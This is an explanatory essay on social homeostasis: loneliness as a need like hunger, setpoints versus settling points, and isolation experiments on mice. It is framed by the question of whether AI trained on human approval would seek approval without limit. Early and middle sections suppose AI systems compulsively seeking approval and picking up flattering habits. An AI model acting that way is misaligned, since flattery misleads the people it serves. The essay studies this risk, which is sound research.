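# Loneliness and social contact as a homeostatic need, and whether an AI's reward for approval would ever be satisfied

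## What a homeostatic need is, and what is being asked about AI

Social homeostasis is the hypothesis that animals, including humans, regulate how much company they keep much as they regulate food, water and body temperature. Too little company produces an unpleasant state that drives the animal to look for others, and enough company ends that state. The psychologist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger and thirst, and over the past decade neuroscientists have searched for brain circuits that regulate the need for company as other circuits regulate those needs. One of them, Catherine Dulac of Harvard, writes in *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025) that growing evidence from humans and animals suggests social interaction is a basic need, alongside food, water and sleep.

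Some AI safety researchers are also interested in human social drives. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, looks to them for ideas about how to give future AI systems good motives. Developers already train AI systems partly on whether people approve of the output. If people can get enough company but a reward for approval has no such limit, these systems might keep seeking approval where a person would stop.

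### Setpoints, errors and drives

The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the way bodies keep their internal conditions fairly steady while the world outside changes. The usual illustration is a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17. The setpoint, the level the system defends, is 20, and the error is 3. The heater runs until the room reaches 20. If the afternoon sun then warms the room to 24, the error is 4 degrees in the other direction. Air conditioning can bring the temperature back down, but a house with only a heater has to wait for the room to cool. A setpoint in the full sense is defended against both shortage and excess, so it is more than a threshold at which seeking stops, though much of the evidence about social life concerns only shortage.

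Hunger has the same parts. A shortage of energy is the error, and it produces the drive, which is the motivation to eat. Formal models treat the drive as a number that measures the distance from the setpoint. Eating reduces the drive. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a pattern that eating, drinking and sleeping share: the effort to restore balance matches the amount of deprivation and ends in satiation, a temporary fall in the value of having more. After a large dinner, another plate is unappealing or even unpleasant, but by morning breakfast is attractive again. Separate groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, control hunger and fullness.

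Kuang and Naik (2026) stress in *How should we teach homeostasis?* that a regulated quantity in the body fluctuates around its set point, and that the set point itself can move when a disturbance lasts. Some physiologists doubt that the textbook examples have set points; *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* makes that case for blood calcium and glucose. A quantity can also hold steady without a target. Water running into a bath with the plug out settles at the level where outflow matches inflow, and nothing in the bath represents that level. So finding that people's hours of company are stable from week to week would not by itself establish that they have a social set point.

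### Isolation, loneliness and the signal account

Applying the model to social life requires distinguishing social isolation, the objective state of having no contact with others, from loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less or poorer contact than one wants. Isolation is like a thermometer reading, while loneliness is like the error, the gap between the reading and the setting. The neuroscientist Kay Tye says in Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company* that a person can feel lonely at a party or fine alone in an office.

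Isolation and loneliness can differ in other species too. *Loneliness Across Phylogeny and a Call for Comparative Studies and Animal Models* (Cacioppo, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments on titi monkeys, which are monogamous and strongly prefer their partners, and squirrel monkeys, whose preference is weaker. After an hour away from their mates, the titi monkeys had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, but the squirrel monkeys did not. The same separation was a large error for one species and apparently a small one for the other. In older Americans, loneliness was associated with a higher risk of dying over a six-year period, and neither health habits nor objective facts such as marital status and the nearness of family accounted for the link. Animal researchers find it harder to distinguish isolation from loneliness, since they can isolate a mouse but cannot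 ask it whether it feels lonely.

Cacioppo proposed that loneliness has a function. Hunger prompts an animal to eat before it starves, and pain prompts it to protect damaged tissue. Loneliness, on his account, is a similar warning that motivates the individual to restore missing social contact, and it evolved because members of a social species need companions to survive and reproduce. Tomova, Tye and Saxe (2019), in *The neuroscience of unmet social needs*, contrast this with the older view of loneliness as a purely bad condition with no useful role. They also make the testable prediction that if loneliness is a drive like hunger, the brain should represent the two in similar ways. Some behavioural evidence already fitted the idea of such a drive. In a 1960 experiment, isolated rats learned to press a bar when the only reward was contact with another rat, and they pressed more when the bar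 gave fuller contact.

Loneliness differs from hunger, though, in that it can make people withdraw as well as approach. *This too shall pass?* gives an evolutionary reason: someone without allies is poorly protected, and strangers may be dangerous. Tomova and colleagues report that chronic loneliness in people typically goes with lower social motivation. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps the heater on for as long as the room is too cold.

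On the signal account, a hunger-like alarm goes off when an animal has too little company. When the alarm is silent the animal has enough, but more might still be welcome. Matthews and Tye (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis*, proposed a more demanding model, in which a detector registers social contact, a control centre compares it with a setpoint, and an effector changes behaviour. In the version that Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026) set out in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, a surplus of company is also an error and can lead to avoidance.

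### The need to belong

Psychologists made a version of the "enough" claim well before neuroscientists did. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argued that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum quantity of lasting, positive and significant relationships. People need frequent, mostly pleasant interactions within a stable bond in which the other person cares about them. Friendly strangers would not satisfy this need, and neither would a devoted spouse who is always away. Gabriel and Schneider (2024), in *The Need for Social Embeddedness*, count more than 30,000 citations of the paper, but complain that it and the work that followed deal almost only with one-to-one bonds.

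Baumeister and Leary listed nine criteria for a fundamental motivation. The most relevant here is that the motive should prompt behaviour that satisfies it and should be subject to satiation and substitution. Satiation means that people who already have enough close relationships should be less eager to form new ones, enjoy the extra ones less and mind losing them less. Substitution means that one relationship can to some extent replace another.

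As evidence of satiation, they cited findings that most of the average student's meaningful interactions were with the same six people, and that a strong majority of men and women preferred a few close friends to many less intimate ones. As couples grew closer, they spent less time with everyone else. As evidence of substitution, they cited a study of old women in which the happiness of childless widows rose with the quantity and quality of their social contact, while the happiness of women with children was unrelated to how much they saw other people. Women in prison also formed make-believe families, with fellow prisoners as parents, husbands and children. Substitution had limits, though, since good friendships did not make up for a bad marriage.

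None of this is strong evidence, and Baumeister and Leary called their conclusions on both points tentative. A new couple may see less of their friends because they have fewer free evenings, not because they need them less. The same objection applies to the students and their six companions. The hypothesis is also weaker than the claim that people have a setpoint. It describes a minimum with diminishing returns beyond it, so a seventh friend need not be a burden. It also concerns how many relationships people hold over months and years, which is separate from how much company they want on a given evening.

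### Three meanings of "saturated"

People say that a need "saturates" when they mean quite different things, and the differences matter for predicting what an agent will do.

Satiation wears off, as it does after dinner. The value of having more falls to zero, then rises again as the need returns. An agent with this kind of need stops regularly, but over a long life there is no limit on how much it consumes or how much total reward it collects.

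With diminishing returns, each unit is worth less than the one before, and the value of an additional unit need not recover or ever reach zero. Suppose the first hour of company is worth 1, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. Ten hours are worth a total of about 2.9, a hundred about 5.2 and a thousand about 7.5. The total grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. If the agent gives up nothing to get another hour, it is always better off with one more.

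A cap on the total reward works differently. Suppose the first hour is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on. The total stays below 2 however many hours the agent gets, but every additional hour still adds something, so an agent that loses nothing by continuing and has no competing aims would never stop. Alternatively, each hour could earn the full amount until the total reaches a fixed limit, after which further hours earn nothing. That agent would stop at the limit and never start again, whereas an animal that has eaten gets hungry again.

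A setpoint gives satiation if the need returns with time. With a setpoint, unlike with diminishing returns or a cap, going further past the target makes things worse.

### Contact and approval

A person can have enough social contact and still welcome approval. Someone who has had guests all weekend may want the house to herself by Sunday evening and be relieved when they leave, yet be delighted an hour later by a message saying how wonderful a host she was. Approval can also fail to relieve loneliness. A man who has spent a month alone at a remote weather station may have a drawer full of letters praising his work and still long for someone to eat supper with.

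The two wants are related. Baumeister and Leary pointed out that people need approval to form and keep social bonds, and suggested that the need for approval might be linked to the need to belong. If people wanted approval only as a means to belonging, then belonging might also reduce their wish for approval. The host's pleasure is weak evidence against this hypothesis, since she already has her friends. Baumeister and Leary also mixed evidence about the two wants. Their case for satiation includes experiments in which children who had just been praised at length stopped responding to further praise. Those experiments are evidence about approval in the short term, but they don't show whether a person can have enough friends or company. Experiments on company likewise don't show whether anyone can have enough praise.

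### Reward, and the argument about AI

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever led to higher reward becomes more likely. The usual objective is to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lists such training signals as one of the three key ingredients of modern AI, along with architectures and learning rules, and describes them as the least explored. The reward does not have to represent a need. A designer can write a reward that rises by the same amount with each unit of what it measures, without limit, one that rises less with each unit, or one that peaks at a target and falls on either side. An approval reward rises when someone else thinks well of the agent, and a connection reward rises with the amount or closeness of interaction.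 Reward shapes a system during training, so a system may pick up flattering habits from an approval reward without pursuing approval as a goal afterwards.

The argument under examination then runs:

1. Human social need satiates because it has a setpoint.
2. An AI's reward for approval or connection would have no setpoint.
3. So the AI would keep seeking approval or connection without limit.

Premise 1 makes a claim about behaviour, that people reach a point where they have had enough, and a claim about what causes it. Diaries and surveys can test the first claim, but testing the second requires experiments that deprive animals or people of company and measure whether they make up the shortage and then stop. Ideally, other experiments would give them too much company. Even if all these experiments supported the premise, they would cover only social contact, so an argument about approval-seeking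 AI needs separate evidence about praise and esteem.

Premise 2 is about engineering and can be checked against the reward that developers actually use. It may also be too simple for systems that learn from more than reward. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, observes that language models, which learn largely by imitating human text, already show behaviour typical of the human drive for approval. It is an open question whether they would also pick up a human sense of having had enough approval.

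As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because an agent can stop without a setpoint. In the example of diminishing reward above, the tenth hour is worth 0.1. If each hour takes effort equivalent to 0.1 of reward, the agent has no reason to go past the tenth hour, although its reward has no setpoint or ceiling. If the effort is only 0.001, it continues to the thousandth hour. The lack of a setpoint is therefore most worrying for an agent that can seek approval with very little effort, as software talking to many people at once might. Adding a setpoint would not settle the matter either, because an agent that defends a level of approval still has a reason to act whenever approval drops below that level.

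## The social homeostasis model

Entomologists once used "social homeostasis" for the way a colony of ants, termites or bees keeps its organisation stable. Matthews and Tye applied the term to the individual in 2019. Their model has a detector, a control centre and effectors, as in Cannon's scheme for the body. When a person overheats, receptors in the skin and brain are the detectors, and the sweat glands are among the effectors. Social contact is harder to measure than temperature, so each part of the model has a more complicated function.

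### Detector, control centre and effectors

The detector has to register both how much contact an animal has and how good that contact is. Quality depends partly on who the other animal is. Matthews and Tye suggest that an animal uses both identity and rank to judge what to expect from a familiar companion, but only rank to judge a stranger. Lee, Chen and Tye (2021), in *The neural circuitry of social homeostasis*, multiply quantity by quality to get a single number, which they call social utility. Ten hours of company with a quality of 0.1 and one hour with a quality of 1 both have a social utility of 1. The formula therefore allows for someone feeling lonely at a party, because plenty of low-quality contact can still add up to little social utility.

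In *Social Homeostasis* (2025), Allsop, Tye and Krystal apply the same multiplication to social media, which may increase the number of interactions while making each worth less than a live one. Suppose an hour of messaging is worth a quarter of an hour in person. Someone who swaps two hours with friends for four hours of messaging doubles her social time but halves her social utility, from 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is probably above zero. In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (2025), Tomova, Towner and colleagues twice left 40 adolescents alone in a room for up to four hours, and the participants reported less loneliness when they had their phones and other devices. Some of that relief may have come from entertainment rather than contact.

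The control centre compares social utility with the setpoint. In Matthews and Tye's version, it may average over a moving window of days or months instead of reacting to every encounter, and it tolerates some variation. It also has to weigh company against other needs. Rats with the high blood sodium that causes thirst investigate a newcomer more than usual, perhaps because wild rats have to tolerate strangers at shared water. Hungry mice eat even when there is an unfamiliar mouse to meet. Matthews and Tye suggest that conditions like these may shift the social setpoint, though a simpler explanation for the hungry mice is that the setpoint stays the same and hunger takes priority.

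The social homeostasis model leaves open whether there is one setpoint or several. A single control centre might treat all contact alike, or separate systems might regulate contact with mates, offspring, companions of the same sex and strangers. If there is only one setpoint, a mother's long days with her baby would make up for not seeing her friends. If there are several, she could have too much contact with her baby and still too little with her friends.

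Effectors include behaviour, such as approaching or avoiding others, and internal changes, such as those in stress hormones and mood. A change of mood might accompany the behaviour or cause it. Allsop and colleagues add the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, digestion and other involuntary functions. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion and its parasympathetic branch calms it. On their account, the control centre shifts the balance between the branches in response to the social situation. If isolation or crowding persists, the imbalance may persist too and contribute to psychiatric illness. Researchers can therefore measure autonomic activity as well as behaviour, but a racing heart has many causes, so it cannot by itself identify a social error.

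### Too much company

Group life provides safety, warmth, play and the chance to learn by watching others, but each additional companion also competes for food, space and mates. Lee and colleagues argue that past some point this competition becomes too fierce, so an animal should regulate its contact to an optimal level and treat too much contact as an error, just like too little.

The cited evidence comes mostly from studies of crowding. Mice housed eight to a cage showed more anxiety-like behaviour and had more corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. In another experiment, the hormone was high after one and seven days of crowding, but not after fourteen. Baboons had more cortisol in their saliva after four days of crowding and after months of it. Among people, crowding at home was associated with poorer mental health and worse household relationships, even after researchers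 allowed for socioeconomic differences. Overall, though, human studies of crowding have given inconsistent results.

Crowding is also an imperfect test of too much social contact. Eight mice in a standard cage have more companions than usual, but each also has less space. If they were still stressed in a proportionally larger cage, that would be stronger evidence of a social surplus, but it would show only that they dislike the situation. To establish that mice regulate their social contact, an experiment would have to show that they reduce it when given the means.

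The definition of social utility also has a problem. Lee and colleagues say that the contribution of quantity rises to an optimum and then declines. If so, a crowded mouse and an isolated mouse can both have low social utility, and a control centre that receives only this number cannot determine whether to send the animal towards others or away from them. The problem disappears if utility keeps rising with quantity, because a surplus then produces a number above the setpoint. The example below uses this simpler version.

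### When the setpoint moves

After a day alone, rodents are usually friendlier than before when they meet others, but after weeks alone they are often aggressive or avoidant. A fixed setpoint does not easily explain this common finding, because longer deprivation should make them even keener for company. Lee and colleagues propose that when an animal tries and fails for long enough to restore contact, its setpoint falls towards the lower level of contact, so the old amount of company then feels like too much.

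Suppose a mouse has a setpoint of 8 and spends eight hours a day in contact of quality 1 with its cagemates. An experimenter then isolates the mouse. For illustration, assume its setpoint stays at 8 for the first week and halves in each of the next three weeks.

| Situation | Contact (hours a day) | Setpoint | Error | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with cagemates | 8 | 8 | 0 | No correction |
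| Alone for one day | 0 | 8 | −8 | Strong seeking |
| Back with cagemates after one day | 8, after an initial rebound | 8 | 0 | Seeking stops |
| Alone for four weeks | 0 | 1 | −1 | Weak seeking |
| Back with cagemates after four weeks | 8 | 1 | +7 | Avoidance or aggression |

The same eight hours of contact match the setpoint after a day of isolation but exceed it by seven hours after a month. The lower setpoint helps the mouse while the isolation lasts, because the error shrinks from 8 to 1 and the mouse wastes less effort on a search that cannot succeed. Matthews and Tye similarly suggest that people who move away from home or change jobs may avoid a permanent error signal by adapting to a new level of contact. By the same reasoning, long crowding should raise the setpoint. That would fit the crowded mice whose stress hormone was back to normal by day fourteen, although they may simply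 have got used to the cage.

The trigger for the shift is unknown. Lee and colleagues suggest that the animal either tracks how long the change has lasted or reaches a limit on the effort it spends trying to correct it. An experimenter could isolate two groups for the same length of time and let only one keep working, without success, for access to other animals. If effort is the trigger, that group should change sooner. The timing varies a great deal by species. Adult mice become more aggressive after 48 hours alone but not after 24, and their aggression keeps rising until it levels off at about four weeks. Rats are still friendlier than usual after seven days. Siamese fighting fish turn aggressive within 15 minutes, which seems very quick for an adaptation to a lasting change, so they may be a different case.

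A movable setpoint makes the model harder to refute. An unchanged setpoint would explain friendliness after isolation, and a lowered one would explain hostility, so the model fits either result. It needs a check that does not depend on the behaviour it is meant to explain. In the example, the mouse that spent a month alone should welcome the first hour of company each day and object only to the other seven. A mouse that attacks in the first minute may have become territorial or fearful instead. Much of the hostility that Lee and colleagues cite is territorial aggression.

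Some people stay lonely for years, so their setpoints must adapt incompletely or not at all. If a setpoint fell all the way to the person's actual level of contact, the error would vanish and the loneliness would end. Matthews and Tye treat chronic loneliness as an error that the system keeps failing to correct.

Cressy and colleagues have since added a tolerated range around the setpoint, which they call the dynamic range. If the mouse tolerates six to ten hours of company a day, seven hours provokes no response. They propose that moderate, manageable stress widens the range, that monotony and trauma both narrow it, and that a wide range makes demanding setpoint shifts less necessary. A mouse that no longer seeks company after isolation might therefore have a lower setpoint or a wider range. Giving it eight hours of company would help to distinguish the two, because it should try to escape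 if its setpoint has fallen to one hour but not if its range has widened. Cressy and colleagues say that future research needs to separate the two mechanisms.

### Differences between individuals

Some people want much more company than others. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* (Bales, Hang and colleagues, 2023) examines what may influence how much social contact a given person or animal needs, including genes, sex, personality, culture and early experience. Sociability differs consistently between individuals in species as different as great tits and cockroaches, and in rhesus monkeys it varies with levels of the hormone vasopressin. Average extraversion also differs between regions of the world.

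Some of these factors could push the setpoint either way. A person who reacts strongly to stress may want more company because it calms her, or less because other people alarm her too. Attachment style, how a person typically relates to those closest to them, may also matter, since anxious people pursue an unavailable partner while avoidant people keep their distance. Bales and colleagues suggest that a couple might share a setpoint, since partners can regulate each other's blood pressure and cortisol. Culture may affect the setpoint from infancy. Cressy and colleagues cite findings that infants in hunter-gatherer societies spend up to 90 per cent of their time in physical contact with an adult or older child, compared with 18 per cent in a Western sample, and they expect the hunter-gatherer group to have higher setpoints.

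Most of this evidence is about how sociable individuals are, and only indirectly about their setpoints. An extravert may see more people because she enjoys them more, tires of them less or gets more invitations. To find her setpoint, if she has one, a researcher would have to see whether she returned to her usual level of contact after being pushed away from it. Bales and colleagues recommend repeated measurements over periods from moments to years, because the level a person defends can vary with mood, surroundings and time of day.

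### What the model predicts

The model makes five predictions about behaviour:

- Seeking grows with deprivation. A mouse that has been alone for a day should work harder for company than one that has been alone for an hour, at least until the setpoint starts to fall.
- Reunion leads to satiation. The rebound should fade as the animal makes up the contact it missed. This may take a while. Neurons that drive hunger go quiet as soon as an animal detects food, but Matthews and Tye note that meeting another animal does not guarantee a good encounter, so the social drive might persist until the relationship is stable.
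- Animals avoid surplus. Given a way out, an animal with more company than its setpoint should leave, even if there is plenty of food and space.
- The motive is specific to social goals. Isolation should raise the value of company by more than it raises the value of food, toys or drugs.
- Animals defend a level. If an experimenter forces contact above or below its usual amount, the animal's behaviour should bring it back.

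The predictions about deprivation and reunion are the least demanding, because any system that responds to a shortage would produce the same results. Avoidance of surplus contact is a much better test of a setpoint. But Matthews and Tye allow that company can be pleasant apart from any need, just as people eat dessert when they are full, so an animal that keeps socializing past its setpoint might be doing it for pleasure. The more weight the model gives to this pleasure, the less reliably meeting the need will stop anyone from seeking more contact.

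Research on body weight has a good design for testing whether animals resist rising above a set level. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes experiments in which researchers infused liquid calories into animals. The animals voluntarily ate less, and stopped eating entirely if the infusion was large enough. After the infusions ended, they kept eating less until their weight returned to its starting point. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. A social version would impose extra company on an animal for several days and then give it control of the door. If the control centre averages over days, the animal should choose less company than usual for a while before returning to its normal amount.

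### Stability without a target

Even a full return to normal would leave room for doubt about the setpoint. In 1977 David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued that a settling point could explain the stability of body weight just as well. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, supplies the equations. Applied to company, they use three quantities: the pull of company, *s*; the strength with which contact already obtained pushes back, *h*, through tiredness, boredom or neglected chores; and the speed of response, *g*. The amount of contact, *C*, changes at the rate

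*g* × (*s* − *hC*).

Contact rises while the pull exceeds the push and stops changing when they are equal, at *C* = *s*/*h*. If *s* is 8 and each hour of contact adds 1 to the push, the mouse settles at eight hours. Isolation takes *C* to zero, where nothing opposes the pull, so when isolation ends the mouse goes to its companions at once and the hours climb back to 8. Twelve hours of forced company raise the push to 12, above the pull of 8, so the mouse withdraws. The mouse defends its level of contact from both sides, although no part of it stores the number 8. In Geary's terms, the 8 is a settling point, which is an output of the system, rather than a setpoint, which is an input.

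Isolation can have an effect like the setpoint shift here too. If a month alone makes other mice more frightening, so that each hour of contact deters the mouse twice as much, it settles at four hours instead of eight.

The two accounts predict different results when company becomes more attractive or easier to get. If the pull doubles to 16, the settling-point mouse goes from eight hours to sixteen. Suppose another mouse has a setpoint of seven hours and corrects each hour of error with a force of 4. A constant pull of 4 holds it at eight hours, one hour above its target. Geary points out that a simple setpoint system under constant pressure comes to rest away from its setpoint. If the pull doubles to 8, this mouse moves only to nine hours. An experimenter could make company much easier to reach and measure how far the hours rise. A small rise would favour a setpoint, though not decisively,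 because a settling-point system could also produce a small rise if the push grew steeply with each additional hour.

For that reason, Wirtshafter and Davis held that only finding the reference signal in the brain would justify belief in a setpoint for body weight. Four decades later, Geary reported that nobody had found it. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* likewise finds no consensus between setpoints, settling points and a "dual intervention point" model that combines them, in which regulation takes over only near an upper and a lower limit. Cressy and colleagues' tolerated range looks rather like that third model. In a computer simulation, the setpoint is written in the program. *[Social] Allostasis (2025)*, for example, gives an artificial agent a setpoint of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for "socialness". In a brain, researchers would need to find a signal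 that represents the target separately from the contact received and the behaviour that follows. They have candidate neurons for the detector and control centre, but for now "setpoint" is best read as a hypothesis about why contact is stable.

A creature with a settling point can have enough company, but how much is enough changes when company becomes easier to get, as it does for the agent whose rewards diminish.

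### Arousal and expectation

Isolation may also make animals more alert, or hungrier for rewards in general, without creating a need for company in particular. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that social challenges are just one kind of stressor among many. Rats isolated for 24 hours developed a stronger preference for alcohol and took more opioids, and both effects went away when they had company again. *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* reports that a week alone made adolescent male mice more interested in both other mice and objects. The adolescents whom Tomova, Towner and colleagues isolated decided faster to make an effort for rewards and learned better which choices paid off. Their baseline session always came first, so practice may have helped, but practice does not easily explain why the effects were stronger in those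 who felt lonelier.

These results count against a motive that affects only social behaviour. They do not rule out a social need with wider side effects, since Matthews and Tye expect some of the same circuits to serve several purposes, including watching for danger. A fairer test would offer animals a choice between company and food that they normally value equally. If the need is social, they should choose company more often after isolation, but not after an equally stressful experience that left their social contact unchanged. If food or a new toy ended the isolated animals' search for company, that would favour the arousal account over the social one.

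Another account of loneliness draws on predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and registers an error when it is wrong. The brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction, acting to make it come true, or discounting the evidence. In *Loneliness and social conformity* (2025), Haihambo, Layiwola and colleagues describe loneliness as a persistent mismatch between the contact a person expects and the contact she gets. They propose that in chronic loneliness, a rigid and pessimistic model of other people makes her read ordinary encounters as rejection. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* similarly proposes that lonely people strongly predict that attempts to connect will end badly, whatever the current evidence. Haihambo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet formalised the account.

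A prisoner in solitary confinement can correctly predict that he will see nobody tomorrow and still be desperately lonely. For the theory to cover him, "expectation" has to mean a standard that his circumstances do not easily change, which is very close to a setpoint. Krupnik (2024), in *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, describes homeostatic setpoints as expectations, and *The Lonely Brain* presents prediction as the way the brain carries out social homeostasis.

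The two accounts disagree about why people withdraw after a long time alone. Their setpoint may have fallen, so that they want less company, or they may want as much as ever but have come to expect that it will go badly. The second explanation fits the finding that lonelier people in economic games expected their partners to be less trustworthy and yet trusted them more. Haihambo and colleagues suggest that these players were conforming to what seemed socially appropriate, but the players may also have wanted the connection enough to take the risk. A direct test would give withdrawn people repeated, unmistakable evidence that a group welcomes them. Those with soured expectations should gradually come more often and stay longer, while those with a lowered setpoint should still go home early even though they believe they are welcome.

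## Experiments on isolated mice

Researchers can isolate a mouse, record from its brain, and switch chosen neurons on or off to see whether its interest in company changes. If switching on a group of neurons makes a mouse with plenty of company seek more, those neurons help drive mice to seek company. Two experiments used this method to look for the parts of a social homeostat. In 2016 Kay Tye's laboratory, then at MIT, reported brainstem neurons that make mice more sociable, especially after a day alone. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active when a mouse is alone and the other when it has company again.

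### Twenty-four hours alone

In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) studied a small population of dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. They compared these with the better-known dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region where animals find stimulation rewarding enough to work for. The team isolated male mice for 24 hours, then measured how strongly other cells excited each population in slices of brain tissue. The connections had strengthened in the dorsal raphe but not in the ventral tegmental area. Moving a whole group of mice to a new cage had no such effect, so a change of surroundings does not explain the result.

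The connections strengthened more in mice that had lived with more cagemates. In the social homeostasis model, a mouse from a larger group loses more company when isolated, so its error is larger. But a system that responded only to the size of the change would behave the same way without a setpoint.

The team recorded neural activity in living mice using a protein that glows more brightly when neurons are active. When a young mouse entered the cage, the resident mouse's dorsal raphe neurons responded more strongly to the first contact if the resident had spent the previous day alone. A new object produced a smaller response than a new mouse.

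The causal tests used optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons and an optical fibre delivers light to them. One kind of protein makes the neurons fire and another silences them. Control mice have the same surgery and the same light, but their neurons make a protein that does not respond to it. Matthews and colleagues put a young mouse under a wire cup at one end of a chamber and measured how long the test mouse stayed nearby. The cup prevented territorial fights and ensured that only the test mouse could approach the other. Activating the dorsal raphe neurons made group-housed mice spend more time near the cup. Silencing them made no difference to group-housed mice, but after a day of isolation it made mice less sociable than the controls.

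It is a little odd, though, that the isolated mice spent less time near the cup with these neurons silenced than they had when group-housed under the same light. If the neurons supplied only the extra drive that isolation creates, silencing them should have returned the mice to their ordinary level of sociability. The seven control mice showed only a trend towards greater sociability after isolation. These neurons also contribute to arousal, so silencing them may have made the isolated mice less responsive in general, although the team found no effect on anxiety-related behaviour.

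### Why the mice avoided the light

Activating the neurons might make a mouse more sociable because it makes company more rewarding, or because it makes being alone unpleasant. To find out which, Matthews and colleagues used light to activate the neurons when there was no other mouse to approach. The mice showed no interest in poking their noses into a hole to turn on the light. When the light came on in one half of a chamber, they spent more time in the other half. In another test, they avoided a place where they had received the light earlier, so they were not just reacting to the stimulation at that moment.

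The team called this a "loneliness-like" state. The mice sought company when it was available and avoided the activation when it was not, while their anxiety and interest in new objects stayed the same. This makes loneliness a better guess than fear. But mice also avoid places where they felt unwell, so avoidance shows that the activation was unpleasant but not what it felt like.

The timing of the activity is also puzzling if these neurons signal a shortage of company. Such a signal should be strongest while the animal is alone and fall when company arrives, yet the recordings showed a burst at first contact. The neurons may instead make a companion more compelling to an isolated mouse. In the model's terms, they would then be part of an effector, which changes behaviour, and some other part of the brain would detect the shortage.

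In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) separately activated the neurons' connections to three brain regions, again in male mice. Activating the connection to the central amygdala made the mice more sociable but did not make them avoid the place where it happened. Activating the connection to another part of the amygdala, the posterior basolateral amygdala, did make them avoid the place where it happened, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. It did not make them more sociable. Activating the connection to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis made the mice rear up on their hind legs more often, as they do when exploring.

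According to the signal account of loneliness, an animal seeks company because being alone feels bad. These results suggest that the bad feeling and the seeking can occur separately, since the researchers could increase sociability without any detectable unpleasantness. In ordinary isolation the two would normally occur together because related neurons drive both. But a mouse that stopped seeking company might still feel the lack of it.

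### Social rank

Mice that live together form a hierarchy. Matthews and colleagues estimated rank from body weight and from contests in a narrow tube, which heavier mice tended to win. They found that all the optogenetic effects were larger in dominant mice. Activation increased sociability and avoidance of the light more in dominant mice than in subordinate ones, and silencing after isolation reduced their sociability more.

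The team explains these correlations by the quality of the company each mouse had lost. A dominant mouse has priority access to food and usually wins its conflicts, so isolation takes away a good life in the group. A subordinate mouse may be in a loneliness-like state even among its cagemates, like someone who feels lonely at a party. This fits the idea that the brain registers both how much contact an animal has and how good that contact is. However, each correlation came from 11 to 17 mice, and dominant mice may have had different brains to begin with.

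In the follow-up, rank again predicted how much activation increased sociability, in 29 mice, but it did not predict how strongly mice avoided the light. If isolation hurt dominant mice more, avoidance should probably also have increased with rank. However, the avoidance test included only 14 mice, too few to rule out a moderate link.

### Five days alone and an hour together

Dulac's group began by studying behaviour. Ding Liu, who led the experiments, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Food, water — and a friendly face* (2025) that to find the neurons for hunger, researchers should look for activity while an animal is deprived of food, not while it is eating. To find the neurons for the need for company, they should look while the animal is alone.

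In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu and colleagues measured how much two adult sister mice that lived in a group interacted in ten minutes. They then housed one alone for five days. On the first, third and fifth days, she had a ten-minute visit with the same sister, who had stayed in the group. They timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching, sniffing, grooming and crawling under her sister.

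Mice of all six strains interacted more after isolation than before. This social rebound was strong in a strain called FVB, moderate in three others, including the widely used C57, and weak in BALB/c and DBA. In FVB mice, it grew over the first twelve hours of isolation and kept growing until the fifth day, but was no larger after seven or ten days. The need for contact may have reached its maximum by the fifth day, although a ten-minute test also limits how much rebound a mouse can show.

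Isolation did not make the mice more anxious or more interested in objects, such as a rubber toy mouse. Unlike group-housed mice, they preferred a chamber with three cagemates to a chamber with one. Their preference for new mice over familiar ones also weakened. These results suggest that the isolated mice wanted their own group back, and they count against the idea that isolation simply makes animals more alert or eager for any kind of stimulation.

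During a reunion the rebound gradually faded, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days. This is the clearest evidence of social satiation in either experiment. It also shows that the mice did not make up for the 120 lost hours one for one. Matthews and Tye had suggested that the brain might average contact over days or months. If it averaged over five days, one hour of company would raise the average by less than one per cent of full-time company, which seems far too little to end the search for company. Either the signal that ends the search depends mostly on recent contact, or an intense hour with a sister counts for much more than an ordinary hour in the same cage.

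### Isolation neurons and reunion neurons

The team then recorded from individual cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that helps control social behaviour. Some cells, which the team called isolation neurons, were active while the mouse was alone and went quiet when her sister arrived. Others, which they called reunion neurons, became active when the two were reunited.

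The researchers sorted the cells by whether their activity rose or fell at the reunion, so isolation neurons by definition became less active when company arrived. But they also became active again when the sister left, and they were more active in mice that showed a larger rebound. The activity of the reunion neurons did not vary with the size of the rebound. Neither group responded to food, a pup, an unfamiliar female from another strain or being held up by the tail as it did to a reunion. Activity in the isolation neurons is therefore rather like the drive in a homeostatic model, which grows with the shortage.

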